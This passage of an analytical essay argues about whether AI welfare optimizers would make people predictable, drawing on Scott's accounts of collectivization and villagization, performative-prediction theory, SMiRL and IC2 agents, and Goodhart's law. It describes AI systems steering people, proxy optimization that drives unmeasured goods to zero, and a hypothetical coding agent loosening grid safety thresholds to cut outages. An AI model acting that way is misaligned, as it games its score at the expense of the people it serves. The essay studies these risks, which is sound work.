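The usual figure for those moved is five million farmers and their families, which DeLong takes from Scott. Many ended up on poor soil, or beside a road on land that didn't suit their crops. Their fields were now too far away to guard easily against pests and thieves. Crowding helped spread cholera and livestock diseases. When herders had to bring their cattle back to a single village, the animals ruined the pasture around it.

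The size of the harm is less certain than in the Soviet case. Tanzania had severe food shortages in 1974 and 1975, but it also had a drought, and the price of imported oil had just quadrupled. The government was building schools quickly at the time, so some families benefited from living near one.

It is also unclear whether the government was seeking legibility. Villages made farmers easier to tax and supervise, but Nyerere's stated reason for them was that the state could not run a power line to every isolated homestead. Even with a perfect register of every household, officials would have had no cheaper way to bring water and teachers to all of them, so by the test in the previous section the stated plan was not legibility-seeking. If the wish to tax and supervise farmers was decisive, the answer might be different.

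Ignorance contributed to the harm, since officials who knew the soil would have chosen better sites. But they could have asked the farmers, who knew which land flooded and which crops would grow where. Instead, officials treated their own knowledge as the only kind that counted. Nyerere even thought it might be necessary to make farmers plant a set acreage of a crop until they saw that it gave them a more secure living. Bad agronomy and coercion made each other worse, because farmers who were free to refuse to move would have avoided most of the mistakes.

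Measurement hardly mattered in Brasília, the planned capital that Brazil opened in 1960. Its designers put housing, offices and shops in separate districts and did away with ordinary streets with corner shops and passers-by. They wanted to create a new kind of society and a city that looked orderly from the air. Scott compares meeting a friend in the main square to meeting someone in the middle of the Gobi desert. The plan included no permanent place for the workers who built the city, and they protested until the government recognized settlements for them outside it. Scott reports that by 1980 three-quarters of the population lived in places the planners had never anticipated. Brasília is a good example of high modernism, but its planners were pursuing an ideal of beauty and modern life, and would have wanted separate districts however much they knew about the residents.

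### When planning from above works

Seabright's broader objection in his review goes beyond forests. He thinks Scott treats two claims as one. The first, which Seabright finds compelling, is that some planners did harm because they mistook visual order for success. The second is that any plan based on simplification and general rules is bound to fail. Seabright considers this a truism if it means only that plans achieve less than their keenest supporters hope, and false of much of modern medicine and agriculture if it means that the world would have been better off without such plans.

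Seabright's best example is infant mortality. Traditional midwives in many poor countries cut umbilical cords with dirty sickles, and he credits the huge fall in infant deaths almost entirely to the modern hygiene and public health that replaced such customs. Traditional medicine also made real discoveries, including an early form of inoculation against smallpox, but listing discoveries on each side does not show that traditional and modern medicine did equally well. He makes the same complaint about Scott's decision to discuss scientific agriculture, which has fed billions of people, alongside Soviet collectivization, which starved millions.

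The Green Revolution raises the question of why high modernism sometimes works. From the 1960s, scientists bred high-yielding wheat and rice that farmers could grow with fertilizer and irrigation across whole continents. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. On a simple reading of Scott, the project should have gone badly, because the seeds were standardized, the science came from outside the village, and local varieties disappeared from many fields.

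One reply is that nobody forced farmers to join the Green Revolution. Governments subsidized the new seeds, but a farmer could watch a neighbour's crop for a season before deciding whether to plant them. Another is that breeders had tested the seeds in many places before anyone planted them widely, and they kept adapting them to local conditions. Stalin and Nyerere imposed arrangements that had never worked at anything like that scale, and then made it dangerous or useless to report problems. On this view, standardization does less harm when the new method is tested first and people are free to refuse it. I find this the more convincing account, though it does not cover every loss, because a farmer who profits from a new seed has no reason to count the local variety that disappears.

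People may also want more predictable lives. A family that survives by reading the weather and planting a dozen crops to spread its risks is very skilled, but one bad guess can leave it hungry. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo found that many poor people who run small businesses would rather have a steady job. Many parents who farm hope their children will work in an office. People sometimes seek order themselves, though Scott tends to write as though it comes only from above.

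The campaign against smallpox shows how much good an authority can do by making people visible. The World Health Organization's intensified programme began in 1967 and at first relied on vaccinating whole populations. This didn't stop the disease in crowded countries such as India, where outbreaks continued among people the vaccinators had missed. From 1973, Indian health workers went from house to house with a picture of a child with smallpox, asked whether anyone had seen such a rash, and offered a reward for reporting a case. When they found a case, they isolated the patient and vaccinated everyone nearby. India had its last case in May 1975, and the world's last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977.

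The smallpox searchers learned where the disease was without first rearranging the villages. Case counts were also an unusually good measure, because anyone can recognize the rash, the disease has no animal host, and a fall in cases is very nearly the benefit that people want. No comparable count exists for how well a person's life is going. Even this campaign harmed people, since some teams broke into homes and vaccinated residents by force.

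### The problem of selection

Scott chose his cases because they failed. The political scientist David Laitin objected that an author who can draw on all of history will easily find examples that confirm his thesis. Suppose that states had tried 1,000 large schemes and ten had ended in disaster. A book about those ten disasters would read the same if states had tried only twelve schemes. To estimate how often such schemes fail, a historian would have to select them without regard to how they turned out and then count the failures.

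Scott claims that a full-fledged disaster requires all four of his conditions. His cases are a reasonable place to test this claim, because a single disaster without one of the conditions would refute it. But because the cases are all failures, they cannot show how often the four conditions lead to disaster when they occur together. Anyone who wants to predict the behaviour of an AI system would need to know that frequency.

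Naumenko's comparison of Ukrainian districts partly avoids the problem of studying only disasters, because it includes districts where relatively few people died. It can show that districts with more collectivization had more deaths under Stalin's government, but not how the same farms would have done under a government that wanted to feed the peasants. An AI system with a welfare objective would be closer to the second kind of government.

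Seabright suspects that storytelling makes the bias worse. He describes a wealthy couple with no winemaking experience who bought a vineyard in the Languedoc, consulted two professors and followed the textbook. Critics praised the wine highly, and the 1986 vintage sold for £65 a bottle, yet nobody who hears the beginning of the story expects it to end well. Readers enjoy seeing experts humbled, so books about successful drainage schemes tend to attract fewer readers.

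### From human states to AI systems

Some of the pressure towards uniformity came from a shortage of capable staff. Hartig needed rules that an uneducated underforester could follow, and one rule for every forest was easier to teach than many. In a passage about cities that DeLong quotes, Scott likewise argues that every concession to diversity takes planners time and money, much as a prison saves money by issuing a single uniform. An AI system could apply a different rule to every plot or household with little extra work, so this reason for uniformity would mostly disappear.

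Slow reports seem to matter less than one might expect. News of starvation reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, but the government did not reduce its demands for grain. When the next harvest was also poor, Stalin cut the targets somewhat but continued collection, insisting that peasants were hiding grain. Faster reports would have changed little, because he already had an explanation for any shortage. An AI system could make the same mistake if it treated every complaint as an attempt to cheat it. It could also receive accurate reports of suffering but give them little weight if its objective counted something else.

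Officials who might lose their jobs or their lives have good reason to exaggerate the harvest, a motive that software reading a sensor lacks. But Soviet peasants also hid grain from the state, because it punished those who revealed it. People would have the same reason to mislead an AI system that used what they told it against them, even if the system itself was honest.

Any planner that had to forecast from limited measurements, including an AI system, would gain from making things alike. Cotta's plan by area, for example, worked better the more closely one plot resembled the next. The modern forest inventory suggests that the temptation to impose uniformity shrinks as measurement improves, but it would remain strong wherever good measurement stayed expensive or people refused to provide information.

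Human states also had weaknesses that protected their subjects. Tanzanian farmers fled, smuggled, worked slowly and traded outside official channels. Scott credits this resistance and the state's weakness with making the resettlement less destructive than it might have been. The government did not have enough officials to watch five million people. An AI system that could watch them all might choose better village sites, but bad sites would be much harder for farmers to leave.

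## When an optimizer gains by making people predictable

Human planners usually had several motives, so history can't show how much they would have gained from predictability alone. Mathematical models and simulations can isolate that gain. They are relevant to two premises of the argument: that a system can raise its score by changing people as well as by learning about them, and that changing them often takes fewer resources.

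### Predictions that change what they predict

A forecast about people often affects what they do, and researchers call such forecasts performative. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that considers a loan applicant risky and so charges a high interest rate. The higher payments make the applicant more likely to default, which helps make the forecast true. Other forecasts make themselves less accurate. If a navigation app reports that a road is clear, drivers may switch to it and fill it up. A forecast that nobody sees or acts on has no effect, so *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it holds that performative effects occur whenever a model makes predictions about people.

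A developer ordinarily looks for the model with the smallest average error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. They write θ for the model's settings and D(θ) for the population as it will be once a model with those settings is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's error on one person z, then the performative risk is

PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over the people z in D(θ).

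The model's settings θ appear twice in this formula, so changing them affects both how the model describes people and what people are like.

The paper's simplest example is a biased coin, which can also be described as a lender forecasting repayment. Suppose half the applicants have good credit records and half have bad ones. The lender forecasts that a share 0.5 + θ of the good-record group will repay, and a share 0.5 − θ of the bad-record group. If it forecast 0.5 for everyone, 70 per cent of the good-record group and 30 per cent of the bad-record group would repay. A higher forecast brings a cheaper loan, so each percentage point added to a group's forecast raises its repayment rate by a fifth of a point. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0.

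| Lender's model | Good records: forecast | Good records: repay | Bad records: forecast | Bad records: repay | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own influence | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Smallest error | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The first lender has overlooked its own influence, so its forecasts are off by four points. If it retrains on the new data, it will forecast 74 per cent for good records, then 74.8, and soon settle at 75. Its forecasts are then exactly right, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never give a reason to change them.

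The third lender does better still, although its forecasts are off by about six points. It exaggerates the difference between the two groups, and this widens the real difference. Repayment is now closer to certain in one group and default is closer to certain in the other, which more than makes up for the bias. The improvement harms applicants with bad records, since fewer of them manage to repay.

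### Learning and steering

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model in use now, and let R(φ, θ) be the average error that a new model θ would make on the population that φ has produced. Then

PR(θ) = R(φ, θ) + [R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ)].

The first term is the new model's error on people as they are today, and a developer reduces it by learning. The term in brackets is the change in error caused by the new model's effect on people, and a developer reduces this term by steering them. The equation is true by definition, since R(φ, θ) cancels out, but it separates these two ways to improve prediction.

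Suppose the lender with the stable model considers switching to the exaggerated one. On today's applicants, the exaggerated model has an error of 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, so a developer who tested it only on past data would reject it. But once it was in use, the change in applicants' behaviour would lower its error to 0.183. The lender could discover this benefit only by trying the model on real applicants or by predicting how they would respond.

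Many organizations test models on real people. Hardt and colleagues point out that a company that chooses its model through randomized experiments on users minimizes both terms together, while one that trains on historical data minimizes only the first. They also note that the distinction applies to objectives other than accuracy. A welfare system that picked policies by their measured results would therefore benefit from steering even if nobody had designed it to steer.

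Their paper gives the commercial example of a video platform that rewards creators for making consistent videos because the audience for such videos is easier to forecast. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (2020) describes a more direct method, in which a platform predicts what a user will do by some later date, then nudges the user towards that behavior before anyone checks the prediction. The nudge makes the prediction more likely to come true, which would impress customers who judge the platform by its accuracy.

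This kind of steering fits the definition of legibility-seeking. If the lender already knew which applicants would repay, it would make no errors and gain nothing by exaggerating. The lender that retrained until it reached the stable model also changed its applicants, but only as a side effect of trying to describe them.

Steering has its own difficulties. A developer generally can't observe D(θ) before deployment, and a search that makes small improvements may settle on a model far from the best. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, also find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. It isn't always clear which of these an existing method relies on, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) leaves the question of exactly how such methods reach their results to future research.

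### How much steering can add

A small shop can't do much to change its customers, but a government can do a great deal to change its citizens. Hardt and colleagues measure this difference with what they call performative power. For each person u, let z(u) be that person's data now, and let z_f(u) be the data if the firm took action f. Performative power is

P = the largest value, over all the actions f open to the firm, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

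Suppose the most disruptive change within a city's authority would alter residents' daily travel time by 20 minutes on average. The city's performative power over travel time would then be 20 minutes. An investigator does not need to know the city's goals to measure this.

Performative power limits the benefit of steering. Let θ_SL be the best model for some existing population, which a developer finds by learning alone, and let θ_PO be the model with the smallest performative risk. Hardt and colleagues prove that

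PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP,

where L is the most that the error can change when a person's data move by one unit.

The factor of 4 comes from adding two changes in error, each at most 2LP. Any model the firm could deploy moves people by at most P on average from where they are now. The populations under two different models are therefore at most 2P apart, and a model's average error differs by at most 2LP between them. This means the error of θ_SL on the population it produces is within 2LP of its error on the population on which the developer trained it. On that training population, θ_SL does at least as well as θ_PO, whose error there is within 2LP of its error on the population it would itself produce.

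If P is close to zero, steering gains the firm almost nothing over learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a company in a competitive market that has to accept the going price. If P is large, the bound may not be informative, as in the lender's case. Suppose its forecasts must stay between 50 and 100 per cent for good records and between 0 and 50 per cent for bad ones, and that a better forecast never causes anyone to default. Starting from the stable model, the lender could then move each forecast by at most 25 points and change the outcome for at most 5 per cent of applicants, so P is 0.05. L is 1, so the bound implies that steering could reduce error by at most 0.2. That is more than the lender's entire error of 0.188, and the actual gain is only about 0.004. If the lender's influence were a hundredth as strong, the bound would be about 0.002, or roughly 1 per cent of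 the lender's error, so steering could gain it very little.

Low performative power rules out large gains from steering, but high power does not prove that such gains exist. Hardt and colleagues study what makes power high in a simple market where people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision. People accept a change only if the burden is no greater than the service's added value to them over their best alternative. A monopoly has the most power, and good outside options reduce that power. If two firms offer interchangeable services, competition can reduce each firm's power to zero.

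An optimizer can have considerable power even where people are free to leave. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report an online experiment on search results in which consistently ranking the top result lower changed its traffic by up to 66 per cent. With some assumptions about how people reach price-comparison sites, they estimate that Google could influence about 30 per cent of such a site's traffic.

A city's welfare system would be closer to the monopoly, because residents can't get a building permit from anyone else and moving away is expensive. The premise that a system can raise its score by changing people therefore seems to hold for a system with that much authority, at least if its score depends on how well it predicts them.

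Personalization removes one of the old reasons for making households alike, so a system that can tailor its decisions to each person would have less need to steer people. But in the same market model, a firm has the most power over people when it can tailor its decisions this way, so the system would also be more able to steer them.

### Agents that earn reward for predictability

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) trained agents whose only goal was a predictable world. The paper used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and comes to repeat those that earn reward. Each SMiRL agent earned more reward for situations that resembled what it had already seen. It kept a running estimate p(s) of how likely each state s was, and earned log p(s) for reaching that state. A state with a probability of one half earned about −0.7, while one with a probability of one in a hundred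 earned about −4.6.

An agent with this reward could do well by sitting still in a quiet place. Berseth and colleagues therefore chose environments that become disordered if the agent does nothing. In the video game *Tetris*, blocks keep falling and pile up unless the player fits them into complete rows, which then vanish. The SMiRL agent learned to play almost perfectly without access to the score, because clearing rows kept the board in a familiar state. Agents rewarded for novelty piled the blocks into new patterns and played worse over time. In other tests, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs and to keep a simulated human figure from falling off a cliff.

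SMiRL agents would also accept temporary disorder to get order later. In one maze, enemies chased the agent, and it could escape only through doors whose positions changed from game to game. Searching for the doors led to many unfamiliar situations, but the room beyond them was safe and quiet. With an added bonus for exploring, the agent learned to search for them. Berseth and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a cartoon of a robot building a shelter. The construction brings many surprises, but the finished shelter protects the robot from the weather. A planner who tolerated a chaotic resettlement to get tidy villages would make a similar exchange.

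The result depends heavily on what the agent observes. If it sees only its immediate surroundings, it can avoid surprise by looking away. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces an agent called IC2 that is designed to prevent this. IC2 keeps a model of things it can't currently see, and its uncertainty about them grows the longer they stay out of sight. Its reward is higher the closer its current belief about the world is to the average of its beliefs so far. It therefore does best when it knows where things are and they stay there.

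Rhinehart and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent in a field with a goat. While the agent chops down a tree, the goat wanders out of view, and the agent loses track of it. An agent optimizing for lasting certainty would first find the goat, which is learning, and then build a fence around it, which is steering.

An experiment called TwoRoom tests the same choice as the goat drawing. One room is empty, and coloured particles move around in the other. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can permanently stop a particle in view by "tagging" it. The small version is a five-by-five grid with two particles, and the large version is a fifteen-by-fifteen grid with five. Rhinehart and colleagues compared IC2 with several other agents, including one rewarded for information gain, meaning how much each new observation reduced its uncertainty.

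| Agent | Particles stopped, small version | Particles in view, small version | Particles stopped, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 66% | 58% |
| Information gain | 0% | 55% | 26% |
| SMiRL | 25% | 27% | 11% |
| Random actions | 61% | 28% | 27% |
| Script with full knowledge | 98% | 91% | 89% |

IC2 found the particles and stopped nearly all of them in the small version. SMiRL, which treated what it saw as the state of the world, often hid in the empty room. The agent rewarded for gaining information watched the particles but left them moving. It stopped fewer than an agent that pressed buttons at random, probably because a stopped particle provides no new information. The random agent stopped 61 per cent, so stopping particles in the small version took little skill. IC2's lead in the large version is therefore better evidence that it had learned to seek them out.

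Rewards that sound alike can therefore lead an agent to treat the things it is uncertain about in opposite ways. An agent rewarded for learning had a reason to leave the particles free, while one rewarded for a world that stays known had a reason to freeze them. In a shooting game, IC2 killed about 28 monsters per episode, twice as many as the random agent, though it received no reward for killing. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that such an agent might learn to trap or destroy living things around it, unless it expected cooperation to reduce its uncertainty more.

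These experiments show that agents can discover steering on their own, but the agents were rewarded directly for predictability. IC2 would have reason to fence in the goat even if its wandering did no harm and a camera could follow it everywhere. A welfare optimizer would not be rewarded for predictability in itself. It would have reason to make people predictable only if this helped it serve them, and the strength of that reason would depend on how much it helped.

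### Predictability as a means

Predictability is sometimes part of welfare. Commuters want short journeys, but they also want to know when they will arrive. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) describes a toy traffic system whose measure of social cost includes the average travel time and how much travel times vary. The most aggressive routing gives the shortest average journey but makes arrival times erratic, so a more cautious setting has the lowest social cost. A system that chose this setting because commuters benefit from steadier journeys would not be seeking legibility, and it would make the same choice even if it already knew every journey time in advance.

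In other cases, predictability helps only because it lets the system make better decisions. Economists measure this benefit by the value of information, which is the expected result of the best decision with the information minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Information that couldn't change a decision has no value in this sense.

Suppose a city provides home help. Half the residents who use it need 8 hours a week and half need 12, but the city can't tell them apart. For each resident, the loss is the square of the difference between the hours needed and the hours given. The city's best choice is to give everyone 10 hours, so the loss is 4 per resident. This equals the variance of their needs, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If the city knew what each resident needed, the loss would be zero, so full information is worth 4 per resident.

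The city could build a model to predict needs. Let r be the fraction of the variance that the model doesn't explain, so r is 1 with no model and 0 with a perfect one. The loss is then 4r.

The city could also standardize the residents, for example by moving them into identical flats with fixed mealtimes. Suppose this halves everyone's distance from the mean, so that residents now need either 9 hours or 11. The variance falls from 4 to 1. If the model still leaves the same fraction unexplained, the loss falls by 3r, from 4r to r. But enforcing the new arrangements costs e per resident. They also do harm k, such as the loss of a garden or of old neighbours, and the city's score omits this harm.

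The system compares 4r with r + e, so it standardizes whenever 3r > e. It should standardize only when 3r > e + k. Let e be 0.5 and k be 4.

| Fraction unexplained (r) | Loss if left alone | Measured loss if standardized | True loss if standardized | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no model) | 4 | 1.5 | 5.5 | Standardize |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | Standardize |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 4.7 | Standardize |
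| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.6 | Leave alone |

With no model, the reform looks like a great success because the measured loss falls from 4 to 1.5, but the true loss rises from 4 to 5.5. This is legibility-seeking, since a system that could already predict every resident's needs would gain nothing from the reform and would save the cost of enforcement by not making it.

The table also supports the reply that better models would solve the problem. Once r falls below 1/6, standardization saves less than it costs to enforce, so the system leaves people alone even though its score still omits the harm. The system only has to predict needs well enough that changing people isn't worth the expense, and it can do that without understanding what a garden means to anyone.

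But improving the model makes each mistaken decision to standardize more harmful, until the model is good enough that the optimizer no longer gains by standardizing. Without a model, standardization leaves residents 1.5 units worse off, because better-matched service makes up for part of the harm. A better model leaves less for standardization to improve, while the harm stays the same, so residents end up 3 units worse off at r = 0.5 and 3.9 at r = 0.2.

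Easier enforcement also lowers the threshold. If automated monitoring cuts e from 0.5 to 0.15, the system stops standardizing only when r falls below 1/20. A model with r = 0.1 was good enough to protect residents before, but it no longer is, because the measured loss is 0.4 if the city leaves them alone and 0.25 if it standardizes them. If AI reduced r and e in the same proportion, the system's choice would never change, but we can't tell from the example which would fall faster.

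Models also cost money. Suppose that the city starts with no model, that e is again 0.5, and that a model with r = 0.25 would cost 2 per resident. Building the model would be best for residents, whose total loss would be 3 including its cost, compared with 4 if they were left alone without it and 5.5 if they were standardized. But the system counts a loss of only 1.5 from standardizing them, so it does that instead. Building the model afterwards would reduce the remaining loss only from 1 to 0.25, a benefit of 0.75 instead of the original 3, which doesn't justify its cost. If the model cost only 0.4, the system would build it but still standardize people, because r would be above 1/6.

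The example favours the worry by assuming that residents comply, that the system knows what enforcement costs, and that the harm is large. In practice, some changes do little harm, and people who refuse to cooperate can make standardization expensive. The inequalities hold for any values of e and k, but only evidence from actual cities could show how large those values are.

### When a system counts every cost

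An agent that measured the true loss correctly would include k, so it would standardize people only when 3r > e + k. If k is 4, it would never standardize them, because r can't be more than 1. If k is 1 and e is 0.5, standardization is worthwhile without a model, since it reduces the true loss from 4 to 2.5, but it stops being worthwhile once r falls below 1/2. A system that ignored k would keep standardizing people until r fell below 1/6, and so would increase the true loss when r was between 1/6 and 1/2.

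Wanting predictability as a means is therefore not a defect in itself. The defect in the example is that the score leaves out the harm, and why a score might do so is a separate problem. By contrast, an agent like IC2, given a bonus b for the lower variance itself, would standardize people whenever 3r + b > e + k. If b were large enough, it would do so even with a perfect model and the harm counted in full.

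A careful system might account for the harm but be uncertain of its size. Suppose there is no model, e is 0.5, and k is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Standardization would then either improve welfare by 2.5 or reduce it by 1.5, an average gain of 0.5, so the system would go ahead. If it could find out k first, it would go ahead only when k was 0, and its average gain would be 1.25. The system should therefore be willing to ask people what they would lose, as long as asking reduces welfare by no more than the difference of 0.75 per resident.

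The residents need to be asked before the move, because asking afterward can't bring back the garden. A system whose score has no term for k would calculate a gain of 2.5 whatever they answered, so it would place zero value on their answers and would not spend even a small amount to ask.

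## When raising measured welfare lowers welfare

The home-help example assumed that the city's score omitted the loss of a garden or of old neighbours. Real scores always omit something, because nobody can list and measure everything that makes a life go well. But omissions do not always matter. A city that counted only income would still do plenty of good if most of the things people value improved along with income. To support the fourth premise of the argument, we need a reason to expect that pursuing the score will damage what it leaves out.

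In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalized this to say that a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, as *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts. This is now known as Goodhart's law, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four different processes that it covers. A measure can fail because people deliberately game it, as French householders did when they bricked up their windows, but it can also fail when nobody is trying to game it.

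### What happens to the things a score omits

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by L features, and people's true utility U rises with each of them. The AI system receives a proxy that rises with only J of the features (J < L). Each feature has a lowest possible value, and all of them draw on the same limited resources, such as money, land or time. Formally, a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C rises with every feature.

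Suppose the system has settled on a final state in which one omitted feature, say time spent in gardens, is still above its lowest value. It could cut garden time slightly without changing its score, then use the freed resources to increase a feature that does count. That would raise its score, so the first state was not the best it could reach. The same reasoning applies to every omitted feature, so a system that reaches the highest possible score drives all of them to their lowest values. It would do this without any hostility to those features, and however much people valued them.

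Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform that recommends videos and posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100, so at that limit, the higher a value already is, the more the others must fall to raise it further. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the score because wellbeing and diversity are hard to measure. The table adds illustrative starting values and assumes that no value can fall below 0.

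| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Wellbeing | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Designers who checked the platform partway through would think they had chosen an excellent proxy, because the score and true utility had risen together. Every later gain in the score lowers true utility, which ends up below where it started.

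### Well-run and badly run societies

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving some features to their lowest values is not always bad on balance. But they prove that the result can be arbitrarily bad if at least one omitted feature can fall low enough and a condition called compactness holds. Roughly, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any given level of utility.

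In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the proof but thinks compactness is the wrong test for when proxies do harm. It is too weak, because a proxy can meet it and still leave people better off if the omitted features can't fall very far. It is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

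Neth uses an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, but the proxy is x alone, perhaps because beauty is hard to measure. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources allow only states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A system that maximizes x has to end with y = 0. Then 2ʸ is 1, so 2ˣ can be at most 19, and x reaches about 4.25. True utility is therefore also about 4.25, wherever the society started.

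| Starting point (x, y) | True utility at the start | After using up spare resources | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Optimization leaves a society that starts at (3, 3) worse off and one that starts at (2, 2) slightly better off. The same proxy can therefore help a badly run society and harm a well-run one. The third column assumes that the system uses idle resources first and leaves beauty alone until they run out, which the model allows but doesn't require. In that case both societies gain at first. The society that starts at (2, 2) then gives up 2 units of beauty for about a quarter of a unit of happiness, so although it gains overall, it would have been much better off if the system had stopped earlier.

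Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. Minimal Balance holds if every best possible state keeps some omitted feature above its lowest value. A system that maximizes the proxy can then never reach the best state. The example meets this condition, since its best state is about (3.32, 3.32), with a utility of 6.64. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some omitted feature is above its lowest value today and every possible state with that feature at its lowest value is worse than the present. Fully maximizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The society at (3, 3) meets this condition, but the one at (2, 2) does not.

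Much of the dispute between Scott and Seabright can be put in these terms. Scott's villagers had spent generations fitting their crops and customs to the place, so a planner who cleared away whatever the records missed was likely to make things worse. Seabright's example was infant mortality, where the starting point was so bad that a narrow campaign for hygiene was bound to help. Neither case settles what a welfare system would find in a modern city, and the system couldn't easily find out. If it can measure only happiness, a society at (3, 3) looks the same as one at (3, 0), though the optimization harms the first and improves the second.

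The result also depends on how far a feature such as beauty can fall. If beauty could drop to −10, both societies would end with a utility of about −5.7. A garden can't shrink below zero size, but loneliness or fear can get very bad. Neth's conditions describe only where optimization ends, so they don't show how soon the harm begins. A system with little power over a city might never optimize far enough to cause harm.

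In the example, the best state has a utility of 6.64, while maximizing the proxy leads to a utility of 4.25. People should therefore be willing to give up as much as about 2.4 units of utility for better measurement that lets the system maximize true utility instead.

### Stopping in time

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study systems that know their surroundings well and maximize a fixed score based on outcomes. In their model, such a system tends to cause a catastrophe, while one that acts at random is safe but useless. A system with suitably limited capabilities can do better than the random one by maximizing a flawed proxy, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software and scores higher when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when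 a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which makes outages rarer but a catastrophic blackout more likely. A less competent agent would have struggled to get any change accepted.

How long a proxy stays useful depends partly on its errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) considers an optimizer that selects only the options with the very highest scores. If outstanding options are more common than enormous errors, the optimizer keeps finding good ones. If enormous errors are more common, most of the top-scoring options only look good, and further selection becomes useless or harmful. A city choosing among five ordinary housing plans faces little risk of this, but a system that searches millions of unusual plans is much more likely to find one that the score badly overrates.

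Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the score as the world changes, so that it includes the features that currently add the most utility for the resources they use. On the video platform, these are always the features with the lowest values, because they take the fewest resources to raise. The designers should therefore reward revenue and engagement at the start and stop once both reach 5, because raising them that far makes the original score unsuitable.

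Neth objects that this requires the designers to measure every feature, and if they could do that, they wouldn't need a proxy. His less ambitious suggestion is to stop whenever life seems to be getting worse overall and then look for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether the optimization is making life better or worse, though people may lack even that if the harm is slow to appear or a recession is making everything worse at once.

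### Income, healthy years and life satisfaction

Income has risen alongside health and education in many countries. But a past correlation between a proxy and a goal doesn't show that maximizing the proxy will maximize the goal, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Income is probably a good target where people are hungry, because they lack things that money buys. As they get richer, income leaves out more of what they lack.

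In May 2026 the United Nations High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP published *Counting What Counts*. According to Asianet Newsable's *UN expert group calls for global shift beyond GDP as progress measure*, the report proposes 31 indicators to complement gross domestic product (GDP), and the group observed that economies have often grown while inequality persisted, the environment deteriorated and people lost trust in public institutions.

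A policy can also raise recorded income without making anyone better off. Suppose two neighbours look after each other's children for free. If the city taxes both of them and pays each to look after the other's children, the records show two new wages, but the children get the same care as before. A system that relied on payroll data would record a similar gain from moving a family off land that fed it and into paid work, and the move would also make the family easier to measure.

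A further problem is that income is mostly useful for getting other things. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a simple example in which a proxy gives a small reward for an instrumental goal, meaning something useful only as a step towards something else. The policy with the best score stays at the instrumental goal and never moves on to the real one. Reaching the real goal gives a far larger reward, but a long stretch without any reward follows, so staying put gives more reward on average. A city whose welfare measure gave even a little weight to residents' savings might keep encouraging them to save and never to spend the money on anything they wanted.

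Healthy life years are the years a person can expect to live in good health. The European Union's version combines death rates with a survey question about whether health problems limit people in their usual activities. Most people want health for its own sake, so this measure is closer to welfare than income is. But it doesn't cover what people do with their healthy years. A city could raise the figure by moving old people out of houses with steep stairs and into supervised flats. They would fall less often, but they might have to give up their dogs and eat dinner at a fixed time. The city could also raise the figure without improving anyone's health, by persuading people that stiffness and tiredness are a normal part of ageing, so that fewer reported a limitation.

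People usually report their wellbeing by rating their lives on a scale such as 0 to 10. This rating covers far more than the other two measures, because losing a garden or a friend can lower it. That partly protects it from the result Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove, which assumes that the system can cut an omitted feature without changing the measured ones. If people with fewer friends rate their lives lower, a system that reduces friendship also lowers the measured score. Premise 4 is therefore weaker for a measure that depends on most of what people care about.

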